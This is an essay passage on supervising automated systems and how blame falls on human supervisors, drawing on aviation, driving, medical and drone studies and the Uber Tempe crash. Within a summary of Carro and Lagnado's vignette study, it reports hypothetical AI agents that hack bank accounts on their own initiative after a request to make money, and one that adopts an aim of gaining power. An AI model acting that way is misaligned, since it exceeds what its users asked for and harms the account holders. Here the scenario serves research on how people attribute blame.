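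A supervisor can fail by intervening too much as well as too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their own first impressions, and accept wrong ones that match what they already thought. The hospital example assumed, generously, that the analyst never vetoes a correct disconnection.

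### Deciding when to step in

Even a supervisor who notices a problem has to decide when it justifies taking over. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods studied this decision for a system proposed by aviation planners, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would stop directing every flight and step in only when something went wrong.

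Dekker and Woods invited four controllers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, along with an airline dispatcher and a pilot. They gave the group a rulebook for the future system and a picture of a radar screen on which two streams of traffic were about to cross. One aircraft had just lost its radio and altitude reporting, shortly after its crew said they were starting to climb. The group had to resolve the situation together.

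One controller wanted to take command of all the incoming aircraft at once. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would waste airspace. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would swamp the controllers with messages. They considered directing only the aircraft at the front, but then nobody would know what those behind would do. A general warning to pilots seemed pointless because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Finally one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

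Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify it, has to restrict many aircraft because nobody knows which ones are in danger, and may cause unnecessary delays. If the controller waits for evidence, the problem gets worse and there may be no time to solve it. They argue that experience can't remove this conflict, because assessing the situation uses up the time available to resolve it.

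They also explain why supervisors may not learn from experience. A close call encourages controllers to intervene earlier. But when they intervene early, they can't tell whether there would have been a collision otherwise. They may then gradually go back to waiting longer, until they have another close call. An analyst who vetoes a disconnection, however, finds out afterwards whether there was an attack, if someone investigates.

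The study is qualitative and small, and its participants discussed a still picture of an imaginary system. But they could not agree on what to do even without a strict time limit, so a lack of time was not their only problem. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors there often couldn't tell whether the automation was already correcting a fault, so they didn't intervene while the fault got worse.

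The hospital's veto is simpler in one way, because the analyst can press the button as easily in the last second as in the first, and doing so keeps the server connected. A controller has no such button, because aircraft can't be paused in flight. The analyst still faces the first half of the double bind. She can object at once without evidence, or inspect the traffic and risk using up the thirty seconds. If the attack is real, a veto leaves her with an intruder on the network and no plan to deal with it. Olson reports a similar problem among pilots. More than 75% of the difficulties they described in overriding automation came from reprogramming it, and far fewer came from taking manual control.

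Dekker and Woods argue that alarms don't solve this, because someone has to choose the threshold in advance, and it usually turns out to be too early or too late. They prefer automation that continuously shows how hard it is working to keep things on target, so the supervisor can start investigating before a takeover becomes urgent. For the hospital, that might mean displaying a server's rising suspicion score for twenty minutes before the thirty-second countdown begins.

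### Feeling in control and feeling responsible

In a survey conducted around 2000 with 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly favoured the approval rule, most often citing control as their reason. They were more willing to accept a veto when time was short, they were busy, or the task was less critical. More than three-quarters said automation had surprised them at some point.

Accepting a veto for less critical tasks makes sense, because a missed error does less harm. Accepting one under time pressure is more worrying, because Olson and Sarter's pilots were especially likely to miss problems when short of time. The pilots in their experiment also held exactly the power that the surveyed pilots wanted, yet often consented to things they had not understood, which suggests that the feeling of control is unreliable.

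Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, examined how a supervisor's options affect her sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch ten videos of delivery drone flights. In each video, the drone got into trouble and a sound signalled that the human should take over. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others a simulated AI had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

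People with a single option made the fastest and most accurate decisions, as expected when the only action they could choose was the right one. They also felt less responsible than everyone else, less like a cause of the crash, and less knowledgeable about it, but they did not hold the drone's developer more responsible.

More surprisingly, people with two, four or six options didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. Having two options instead of one was enough to restore the sense of responsibility. Rejecting every action couldn't have saved the drone, and most people didn't treat it as a real choice, doing so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

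Faas and colleagues take this to mean that designers can remove bad options without making supervisors feel like bystanders. But they warn that a designer could leave in a useless second option, and the supervisor might then feel responsible for the outcome although she had no real choice. They consider such oversight ineffective and think it should not satisfy legal requirements.

The last flight gives some support to that worry. Nobody could have prevented that crash, whether they had one option or six, yet people with a choice felt more responsible afterwards. But they had also made more mistakes in earlier flights, and their answers may reflect those crashes too. A cleaner test would have compared people who had made the same number of mistakes. The participants were also amateurs with nothing real at stake.

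A second set of experiments is more reassuring. In two laboratory studies from 2019, Douer and Meyer had people classify items with the help of automated systems of varying quality. They used the entropy measure described earlier to calculate how much each person influenced the results, and asked participants to rate their own contribution. The ratings closely followed the model's predictions, and people who had little influence generally knew it.

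The one systematic exception was people who were poor at the task but had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than the model predicted for someone acting rationally. They really did influence the results more, so this was not an illusion of control, but their influence made the results worse.

### Whether blame can create control

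An employer might defend the veto rule by arguing that the analyst will watch more carefully if she knows she will have to answer for every wrong disconnection. That would increase her share of control, bringing it closer to her share of blame.

There is some evidence that accountability improves people's performance with automated systems. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites that result and a 2017 experiment by Shah and Bliss as evidence for this effect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found that accountability reduces some biases and encourages more complex thought.

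Making people accountable worked less well on professionals. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make airline pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when analysing the data afterwards, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may do both. Professional pilots also already answer to an airline and a regulator, so one more demand from a researcher may not have changed much.

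Whether accountability helps also depends on the kind of error. In Skitka's tasks, a reliable gauge or map was always on the screen, so anyone who made the effort to look could catch the mistake, and accountability can motivate people to make that effort. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed problems partly because the automation gave them poor feedback, which accountability would not have improved.

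The hospital example shows how this can work against the supervisor. Suppose the notices leave out the traffic, so the analyst recognises only 20% of the false alarms she looks at. If she looks at half of the notices, she sees 5 of the year's 10 wrong disconnections and stops 1. If the threat of blame makes her look at every notice, she sees all 10 and stops 2. But she has then looked at 8 wrong disconnections and let them through, instead of 4, so an investigator can find twice as many occasions on which she apparently could have stopped one and did not.

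If she could recognise 60% of the false alarms, the same increase in attention would raise the number she stops from 3 to 6. Accountability therefore helps most when the organisation has already given its supervisors good information, and in those cases it can create real control.

Fear of blame could also push her towards bad vetoes. If people criticise her for lost laboratory results but never for attacks, she can protect herself by objecting whenever she is unsure. If she looked at every notice and vetoed 2% of the 990 correct disconnections, she would block about 20 of them in the year, while she could stop at most 10 wrong ones. Her influence would grow, as it did for Douer and Meyer's weaker participants, and the hospital might be less safe. If people blamed her only for attacks, she would have a reason never to press the button.

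Blame can make someone more careful only if she expects it and knows beforehand what she will have to answer for. The people in Elish's cases did not know which reading they would later have to explain. Olson describes a related double bind, in which a pilot is responsible for the aircraft but lacks the authority to override part of its automation. He cites research from several fields in which separating responsibility from authority in this way led to poor operation.

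Employers can measure how much control their supervisors have. Neely suggests planting known errors among the cases that reviewers check and counting how many they catch. The hospital could do this with simulated alarms on a test server. If attentive analysts caught only two in ten, the managers would learn before a patient was harmed that the notices were inadequate. They could also judge the next analyst who missed an alarm fairly, knowing that most of her colleagues would have missed it too.

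## Experiments on how observers assign blame

Most people who judge a supervisor after an accident hear what the machine did, what the supervisor did or failed to do, and who got hurt, but never learn how many errors a careful person in the same job would have caught. Psychologists study such judgements with *vignettes*, short invented stories about a harm. Participants read a story and rate how much each party is to blame, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers write versions that differ in one detail, such as whether a person or a computer was steering, and assign them to participants at random. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to that detail.

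Participants usually rate each party's blame separately, so the ratings need not add up to 100, and one party's rating can rise without another's falling. To estimate the supervisor's share of the blame, we have to divide the supervisor's rating by the sum of the ratings for everyone in the story.

### When the driver and the car both fail

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments run in the United States between 2016 and 2019. In the main stories, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The primary driver steers, while the secondary driver watches and should step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a person or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot resembles the case where a machine steers and a person watches.

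Each story ends in one of two ways. In a missed intervention, the primary driver is heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve. In a bad intervention, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian.

After bad interventions, participants blamed the driver who had swerved, with little difference between human and machine drivers. In the first experiment, making this mistake raised a driver's blame rating by about 64 points. After missed interventions, when both drivers had made a mistake, the human's blame rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in each of the first two experiments.

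Participants were also more lenient towards a machine that shared control with a person. In the second experiment, a self-driving car with no human driver got a rating of about 76 for hitting the pedestrian. A car that made the same mistake while its human supervisor did nothing got about 60, much as Elish would expect.

The gap between human and machine was much smaller in some later experiments. The last two columns below follow from the regression that Awad and colleagues used to separate the effect of being human from the effect of being the secondary driver.

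| Experiment | Participants | Extra points for the human, on average | When the human supervised | When the human drove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | 16.9 | 15.1 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | 17.5 | 10.7 | 24.3 |
| 3, a choice between killing one person or five | 389 online workers | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 4, written like a news article | 375 online workers | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
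| 5, the same articles | 2,000 people representing the US population | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The fourth and fifth experiments used the same articles and questions, so the wording can't explain why the gap fell from 10.7 points to 2.6. Chance is also unlikely to explain the fall, which is about 3.5 times its standard error. The most obvious difference is who took part. The online workers came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first two experiments, their median age was 32 or 33, and more than half had a university degree. The national sample had a median age of 49, and 30% had a degree. Awad and colleagues did not establish which difference between the groups mattered.

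The earlier fall, from about 17 points to 10.7, has more possible causes. Participants in the fourth experiment read one story, written like a news report, instead of two, and they rated only blame, while the ratings in the first three experiments also included how far each driver had caused the death.

Awad and colleagues present the fifth experiment as a replication, and the human did get more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups they compared. But the subgroups overlap, so these aren't 33 separate confirmations. The size of the gap also matters for their warning that juries may let carmakers off too lightly. When a human supervised the car, the human's share of the blame was about 56% in the first experiment and 51% in the fifth, compared with 50% for an even split.

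The gap also didn't depend consistently on whether the human had the last chance to act. In the first two experiments, the human received less extra blame for supervising than for driving, and in the others the difference was small or absent. The extra blame may therefore come more from being human than from being a supervisor. Awad and colleagues mention earlier research in which people preferred voluntary actions to physical events as explanations, but they leave open whether people see a self-driving car as an agent, a physical cause or something in between.

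These supervisors also had considerable control, since they could have saved the pedestrian by swerving, so giving them about half of the blame is not obviously unfair. To find out whether observers create crumple zones, researchers have to reduce the supervisor's control and see whether the blame also falls.

### One mistake or two

Other researchers have found that people judge machines more harshly than humans. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study of semi-autonomous cars led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University. Drivers of these cars must be ready to take over at any moment. Participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises related findings in which people judged a crash caused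 by automation more harshly than an equally severe crash caused by a human, and thought the victims of the automated crash deserved more compensation.

This can be consistent with what Awad and colleagues found, because they compared a person and a machine that had both failed in the same crash. The harsher judgements came from comparing a crash caused by automation with one caused by a human. Other experiments also found no leniency towards machines that fail alone. In one experiment in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read six stories in which a sole driver made a mistake and crashed. They blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes, and blamed both less when the situation was complex.

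In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) had 628 participants read about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine each acted independently. Participants put more blame on the party that broke a norm, with no difference between people and machines. In the last of the three studies, blaming one party more also meant blaming the other less.

Observers seem to look first for someone who made a mistake. If only the machine made one, they blame it and its makers at least as much as they would blame a person. If a human was also supposed to prevent the harm and didn't, observers count that as a second mistake and blame the machine less. An organisation can add this second mistake just by appointing a supervisor. If the hospital's program disconnected a server by itself, people would hear about a faulty detector. If an analyst was on shift, they would also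 hear that she failed to stop it, whether or not thirty seconds was enough time.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

People can judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same act and still blame the machine more for a particular harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) made both comparisons. In its basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, but they blamed the user more if the user had explicitly ordered the hacking. To compare a human and an AI in the same role, the study then swapped them, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking.

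| Act | Average blame for an AI | Average blame for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the other to make money | 26 | 50 |
| Telling the other to hack bank accounts | 57 | 87 |
| Hacking on explicit orders | 47 | 87 |
| Choosing to hack after an order to make money | 74 | 94 |

In each row, the person got between 20 and 40 points more blame than the AI. But an AI that chose to hack (74) got more blame than a user who only asked it to make money (50). The AI and human figures come from separate experiments, whose participants had average ages of about 38 and 45, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the participants.

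Carro and Lagnado think that perceived autonomy explains much of this pattern. A person who receives an order to commit a crime can refuse, whereas participants may have seen the AI as bound by its instructions. However, giving the AI still more autonomy made little difference. When it developed its own aim of gaining power and then hacked the accounts, participants blamed it about as much as when it only chose the method.

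How much participants blamed the user also depended on who else was in the story. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests. They also gave the user a new fault, leaving the AI unsupervised after instructing it. Participants nevertheless blamed the user less, while their blame for the AI stayed about the same. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same.

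These users gave instructions and had no veto, so the numbers don't apply directly to supervisors. But the effect of adding a developer matters for accident reporting. A news story that details the operator's actions and never mentions the vendor may lead readers to blame the operator more, even if every sentence is accurate.

### Options that nobody could use

A veto window gives the supervisor an option that may be useless in practice. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that observers held people more responsible for an AI's mistake if those people could in theory have taken control, even when the people in the story lacked the time or ability to do so, as in a self-driving car crash.

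The manual mode also reduced the blame observers gave to the manufacturer and the AI, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control*. This is the best experimental evidence for a moral crumple zone, because the manual mode shifted blame from the technology to the human even though using it could not have prevented the harm.

Arnestad and colleagues examined two explanations. A manual mode may strengthen the belief that the human caused the accident, or it may make it easier to imagine the human acting differently. An observer who knows there was a button can easily think "she could have pressed it", and may not ask how she would have known to press it. In another of their experiments, people preferred to have a manual mode even when the AI was more efficient and the extra mode cost more. Supervisors may therefore ask for manual control that later increases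 the blame they receive.

Observers can also blame a supervisor just as much when they recognise that the supervisor was less able to act. In another online experiment, 250 people read one of five stories about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time. In each story, the car suddenly asked the driver to take over, the driver failed to, and the car crashed. The driver had either been paying attention or been distracted for a few seconds or several minutes, by using the car's entertainment system or by letting their mind wander.

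Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware and so less able to take control. They still held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. It made no difference whether the distraction was deliberate.

Harsh judgement is defensible for the driver who chose to play with the entertainment system. Like the drunk driver in the philosophers' example, that driver caused their own later inability to react. Harsh judgement is harder to defend when the driver's mind wandered, because that is a predictable effect of watching a machine that almost always works. The researchers did not tell participants about this effect, and 201 of the 250 never or rarely drove such cars. Many of those who explained their ratings said the driver had agreed to supervise. People with more experience of supervising such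 cars might be more forgiving, but the experiment can't show whether they are.

### Approval and veto

Only one of these lines of research directly compares blame under approval and veto rules. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, describes two experiments about an AI that sorts hospital patients by urgency. The AI wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies.

In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions of a scenario about a hospital AI. The AI worked under an approval rule in one version, under a veto rule in another, and without human control after the hospital deployed it in the third. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the nurse who operated the system, the IT staff who designed it, the hospital board that commissioned it, and the AI itself.

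The nurse's ratings were very similar under approval and veto, but both differed from her rating in the version without human control by more than 1.39 standard deviations. The IT staff's and the board's ratings also hardly differed between approval and veto, but changed by more than 0.73 standard deviations when the human had no control. The AI's rating was effectively the same in all three versions.

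In the earlier illustration, the analyst's share of influence was 62% under the approval rule but only 1.5% under the veto rule. If people judge her as they judged the nurse, the hospital could take away most of her influence by switching from approval to veto, yet leave her blame almost unchanged.

Equal blame could still be fair if the nurse looked at the patient's record and misjudged it, because she made the same mistake whether she then clicked yes or let the decision stand. But under a veto rule she may have been treating another patient at the time, and observers who blame her equally under both rules risk mistaking her silence for approval.

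The second experiment had 520 participants and also varied the quality of the system's design. It used Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard of control, which requires a system that responds to moral reasons and someone who understands it and can answer for its behaviour. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board significantly more when the system failed this standard, though this explained only about 2% and 3% of the variation in their respective blame ratings. Blame for the nurse, who was nearest the patient, did not change significantly. Her share of the total would therefore fall a little, but she would probably not feel any relief.

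Neither experiment varied the length of the veto window. Observers might blame a nurse who had five seconds to veto differently from one who had an hour, although the manual-mode results give little reason to expect this.

Other experiments show that observers assign less responsibility to the human when the story gives the human a clearly smaller role. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (2026), 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 4.4 and then 3.9, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and then 4.8. Participants also rated the human as having less control, which is unsurprising because the stories described how much authority the human had.

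*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result for cars, in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, likewise found that how much participants blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so.

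Observers do care about control, but they seem to judge it mainly by a person's formal authority and options. Taking away the nurse's role changes their judgement a great deal, much more than leaving her in the role without enough time or attention to perform it. A short account of an incident at the hospital might easily omit how little information and time the analyst had.

### Judging an operator who followed the alarm

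Only one of these studies lets us directly compare calculated control with blame from people who know the job. The control room where the operator's share was zero under the entropy model was in an Israeli cheese factory. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) also asked people at the factory to judge the operator.

The factory in the story had 30 milk containers, with sensors that reported when a container was empty. The operator then pressed a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reported that a full container was empty. The operator flushed a full container after one of these false alerts, ruining about 2,000 litres of milk worth 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier but was away from the control room.

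Obeying the alerts was the best policy, as they were correct 99.975% of the time. Even if the operator suspected that a container was still full, walking over to check would cost an average of about 748 shekels in lost production, while trusting the alert had an expected loss of about 11 shekels.

A control-room operator who judged the case mostly agreed and assigned little responsibility to the operator in it. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held that operator fully responsible, and a production worker gave a similar assessment. Their main objection was that the operator should have consulted the supervisor.

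That objection has some merit, because a telephone call takes less time than a fifteen-minute inspection, and the calculation didn't include calls. But the 30 containers produced about 144 correct alerts a day, so an operator who called about every alert would make nearly 3,900 calls a month to catch one error. The managers were judging one alert they knew was false, while the operator had to choose a policy for all of them.

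Five raters are too few to show how managers in general would respond, but the disagreement fits a pattern the same researchers had found in the laboratory, where people assigned more responsibility to another person than to themselves in the same situation. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues suggested that supervisors can feel responsible even when they have little real choice, and their managers may judge them more harshly than they judge themselves.

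### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Researchers study legal blame by asking members of the public to act as *mock jurors*. The jurors read a summary of a patient's lawsuit and decide whether the defendant met the required standard of care. They answer yes or no instead of giving a rating, so the result is the percentage who side with the patient.

In a 2025 NEJM AI study, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave 1,334 adults acting as jurors one of two malpractice cases. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case and lung cancer in the other. The researchers randomly divided the jurors in each case into five groups, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for all five.

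| What the jurors learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

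In every version of a case, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. A correct warning from the AI raised the proportion of jurors who found the radiologist at fault in the brain case by nearly 17 percentage points. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, it made no significant difference unless jurors learned how rarely the AI missed a problem.

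Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein explaining that people tend to see AI as magic that gets everything right. Learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. In the brain case, disclosing the error rate removed the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI. In the cancer case, it lowered the figure by less than 6 points, which could be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

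The jurors may also have given the error rate too much weight. Most patients with stroke symptoms don't have a bleed, so an alarm that is right half the time is a strong reason to look again. Yet jurors who knew about the false alarms were no more likely to find fault than jurors who weren't told about any AI. Publishing error rates can therefore protect people who reasonably overrule a machine, but it can also excuse people who should have heeded the warning.

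These cases show that adding a machine can change the standard by which people judge the human, even when the human does the same thing. They are not clear examples of a crumple zone, because the radiologist always made the final decision and the AI either gave correct advice or made the same mistake as the radiologist.

The same researchers then tested whether the order of work matters. The study appeared in Nature Health in March 2026, and its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the details. In the experiment, 282 mock jurors read about the brain bleed, which the AI had flagged correctly. Half were told that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The rest were told that the radiologist had also looked at it beforehand without the AI. In both versions, the radiologist wrongly concluded that there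 was no bleeding, and the patient received a drug that made the bleeding worse.

When the radiologist made a single reading, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist made two. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist, but the counts give about 41%.

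The jurors may have seen the extra reading as careful, or they may have valued an opinion formed without the AI's influence. The design can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who formed an opinion without the AI also read the scan twice. It also doesn't show whether two readings would help if the AI missed the bleed, as AJMC (2026) notes.

The extra reading did not help this patient, since the diagnosis was the same. It might help others, but in the 2026 trial with heart sounds, physicians who had to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer did no better once the AI became unreliable. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading because it protects radiologists in court and find that it catches few additional errors.

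### What blame encourages supervisors to do

The mock-juror results also suggest how blame could change a supervisor's decisions. Baird argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Patients then undergo follow-up tests they may not need, with the added anxiety and cost. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, earlier experiments by Tobia and colleagues similarly found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to the use of AI in precision medicine.

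Military vignettes raise a similar concern about vetoes. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises a study in which a drone pilot could launch a strike that put a child at risk, or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

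If the hospital's analyst vetoes a disconnection and an attacker turns out to be on the network, she has overruled a correct machine, much like the radiologist in the worst group. If she allows a wrong disconnection, the machine was wrong too, and some of the blame may go to it. When she can't tell which case she is facing, doing nothing may be safer for her reputation. That could make the veto even less useful, although none of these experiments tested analysts who expected to be judged this way.

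### From a written story to a real accident

A vignette settles facts that people argue about for months after a real accident. The story of the two-driver car makes clear that swerving would have saved the pedestrian. After a real crash, investigators would have to establish that, as well as when the supervisor could have seen the danger and what the controls would have done. Fixing these facts lets researchers isolate the effect of one detail. However, vignettes don't show how accurately observers estimate control when the facts are uncertain, or how much blame a supervisor deserves.

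Researchers can make the stories more realistic by basing them on real events, as Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021) did in *Plenty of blame to go around* with a fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle. But participants still know they are in a study. Awad and colleagues reply that the known differences between hypothetical and real situations mostly concern how people would act themselves, and that judgements of other people may carry over better. They acknowledge that emotional details, opinion pieces and community leaders would also influence the public's reaction to a crash.

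These influences take time, but participants in vignette studies usually give their judgement within minutes. An experiment that measured blame only once, after an early article about Flight 447, would have missed the later shift of blame from the crew to the companies. Researchers could show participants an early news report and then the final investigation, and measure whether they blame the supervisor less afterwards, but the experiments described here did not do this.

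Mock jurors also read only a summary of the case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. A lawyer negotiating a settlement may still care about a 22-point difference among mock jurors, but factors such as insurance and the hospital's contract with the vendor also affect who pays. To find out whether supervisors lose their jobs, licences or freedom, we need records of actual cases.

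## Who was punished in real cases

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the driving system, and its employee Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Prosecutors charged Vasquez and declined to charge Uber. Kroll and colleagues count the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone. Investigators documented it so thoroughly that we can compare what Vasquez could have done with the blame she received.

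### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
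| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies Herzberg as a bicycle, after several changes | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
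| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. It expected the driver to handle any real emergency during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

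At that speed, the car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. The system predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds ahead, so even an immediate alert would have come too late for anyone to stop the car. Vasquez could have prevented the collision only by noticing Herzberg before the system gave any sign of trouble.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The low figure assumes that the driver saw her only after leaving the curve, since drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane. American road designers usually allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and begin braking, so an attentive driver had a real chance to react but not much time to spare. The NTSB concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022),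 Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg. In *Death By Uber 4*, a human-factors analysis of the crash, Green argues that some normal drivers would have hit her too.

Vasquez was inattentive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. On her first lap that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the road where the crash later happened. Her personal phone streamed the talent show *The Voice* throughout the drive. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had instead been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone by her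 right knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

### Protections that Uber had removed

The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars to stop the interference.

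Uber also cut the staff in each test car from two employees to one in the autumn of 2017. Before then, one employee had watched the road while the other recorded what the system did. Giving both jobs to a single driver allowed Uber to run more cars. Former employees told Wired that managers had urged them to "crush miles". Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain about poorly trained drivers and to ask for a second person in every car.

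Uber banned drivers from using phones but rarely enforced the ban. Every car had a camera facing the driver, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Two drivers who lost their jobs for taking photographs told Wired that they would never have done it with a colleague in the car. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager.

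### One conviction and several settlements

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's light supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with methamphetamine in her blood.

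The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, but Green thinks its wording has that effect. In his reading, accident investigators use "probable cause" for the last event before a crash and "contributing factor" for earlier ones, so the person at the controls is usually the probable cause, however serious the earlier mistakes were. Green is astonished that the NTSB described complacency as a predictable effect of Vasquez's job and still listed her first among the causes.

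Maricopa County's prosecutor referred the question of Uber's criminal liability to another county because of a potential conflict of interest (WAMC, 2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter gave no further explanation, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, so she may have thought that Uber's conduct was lawful, or only that she couldn't prove a crime.

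Eighteen months later, in September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on an Arizona law journal's website. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, a felony that could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor had told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share some of the blame.

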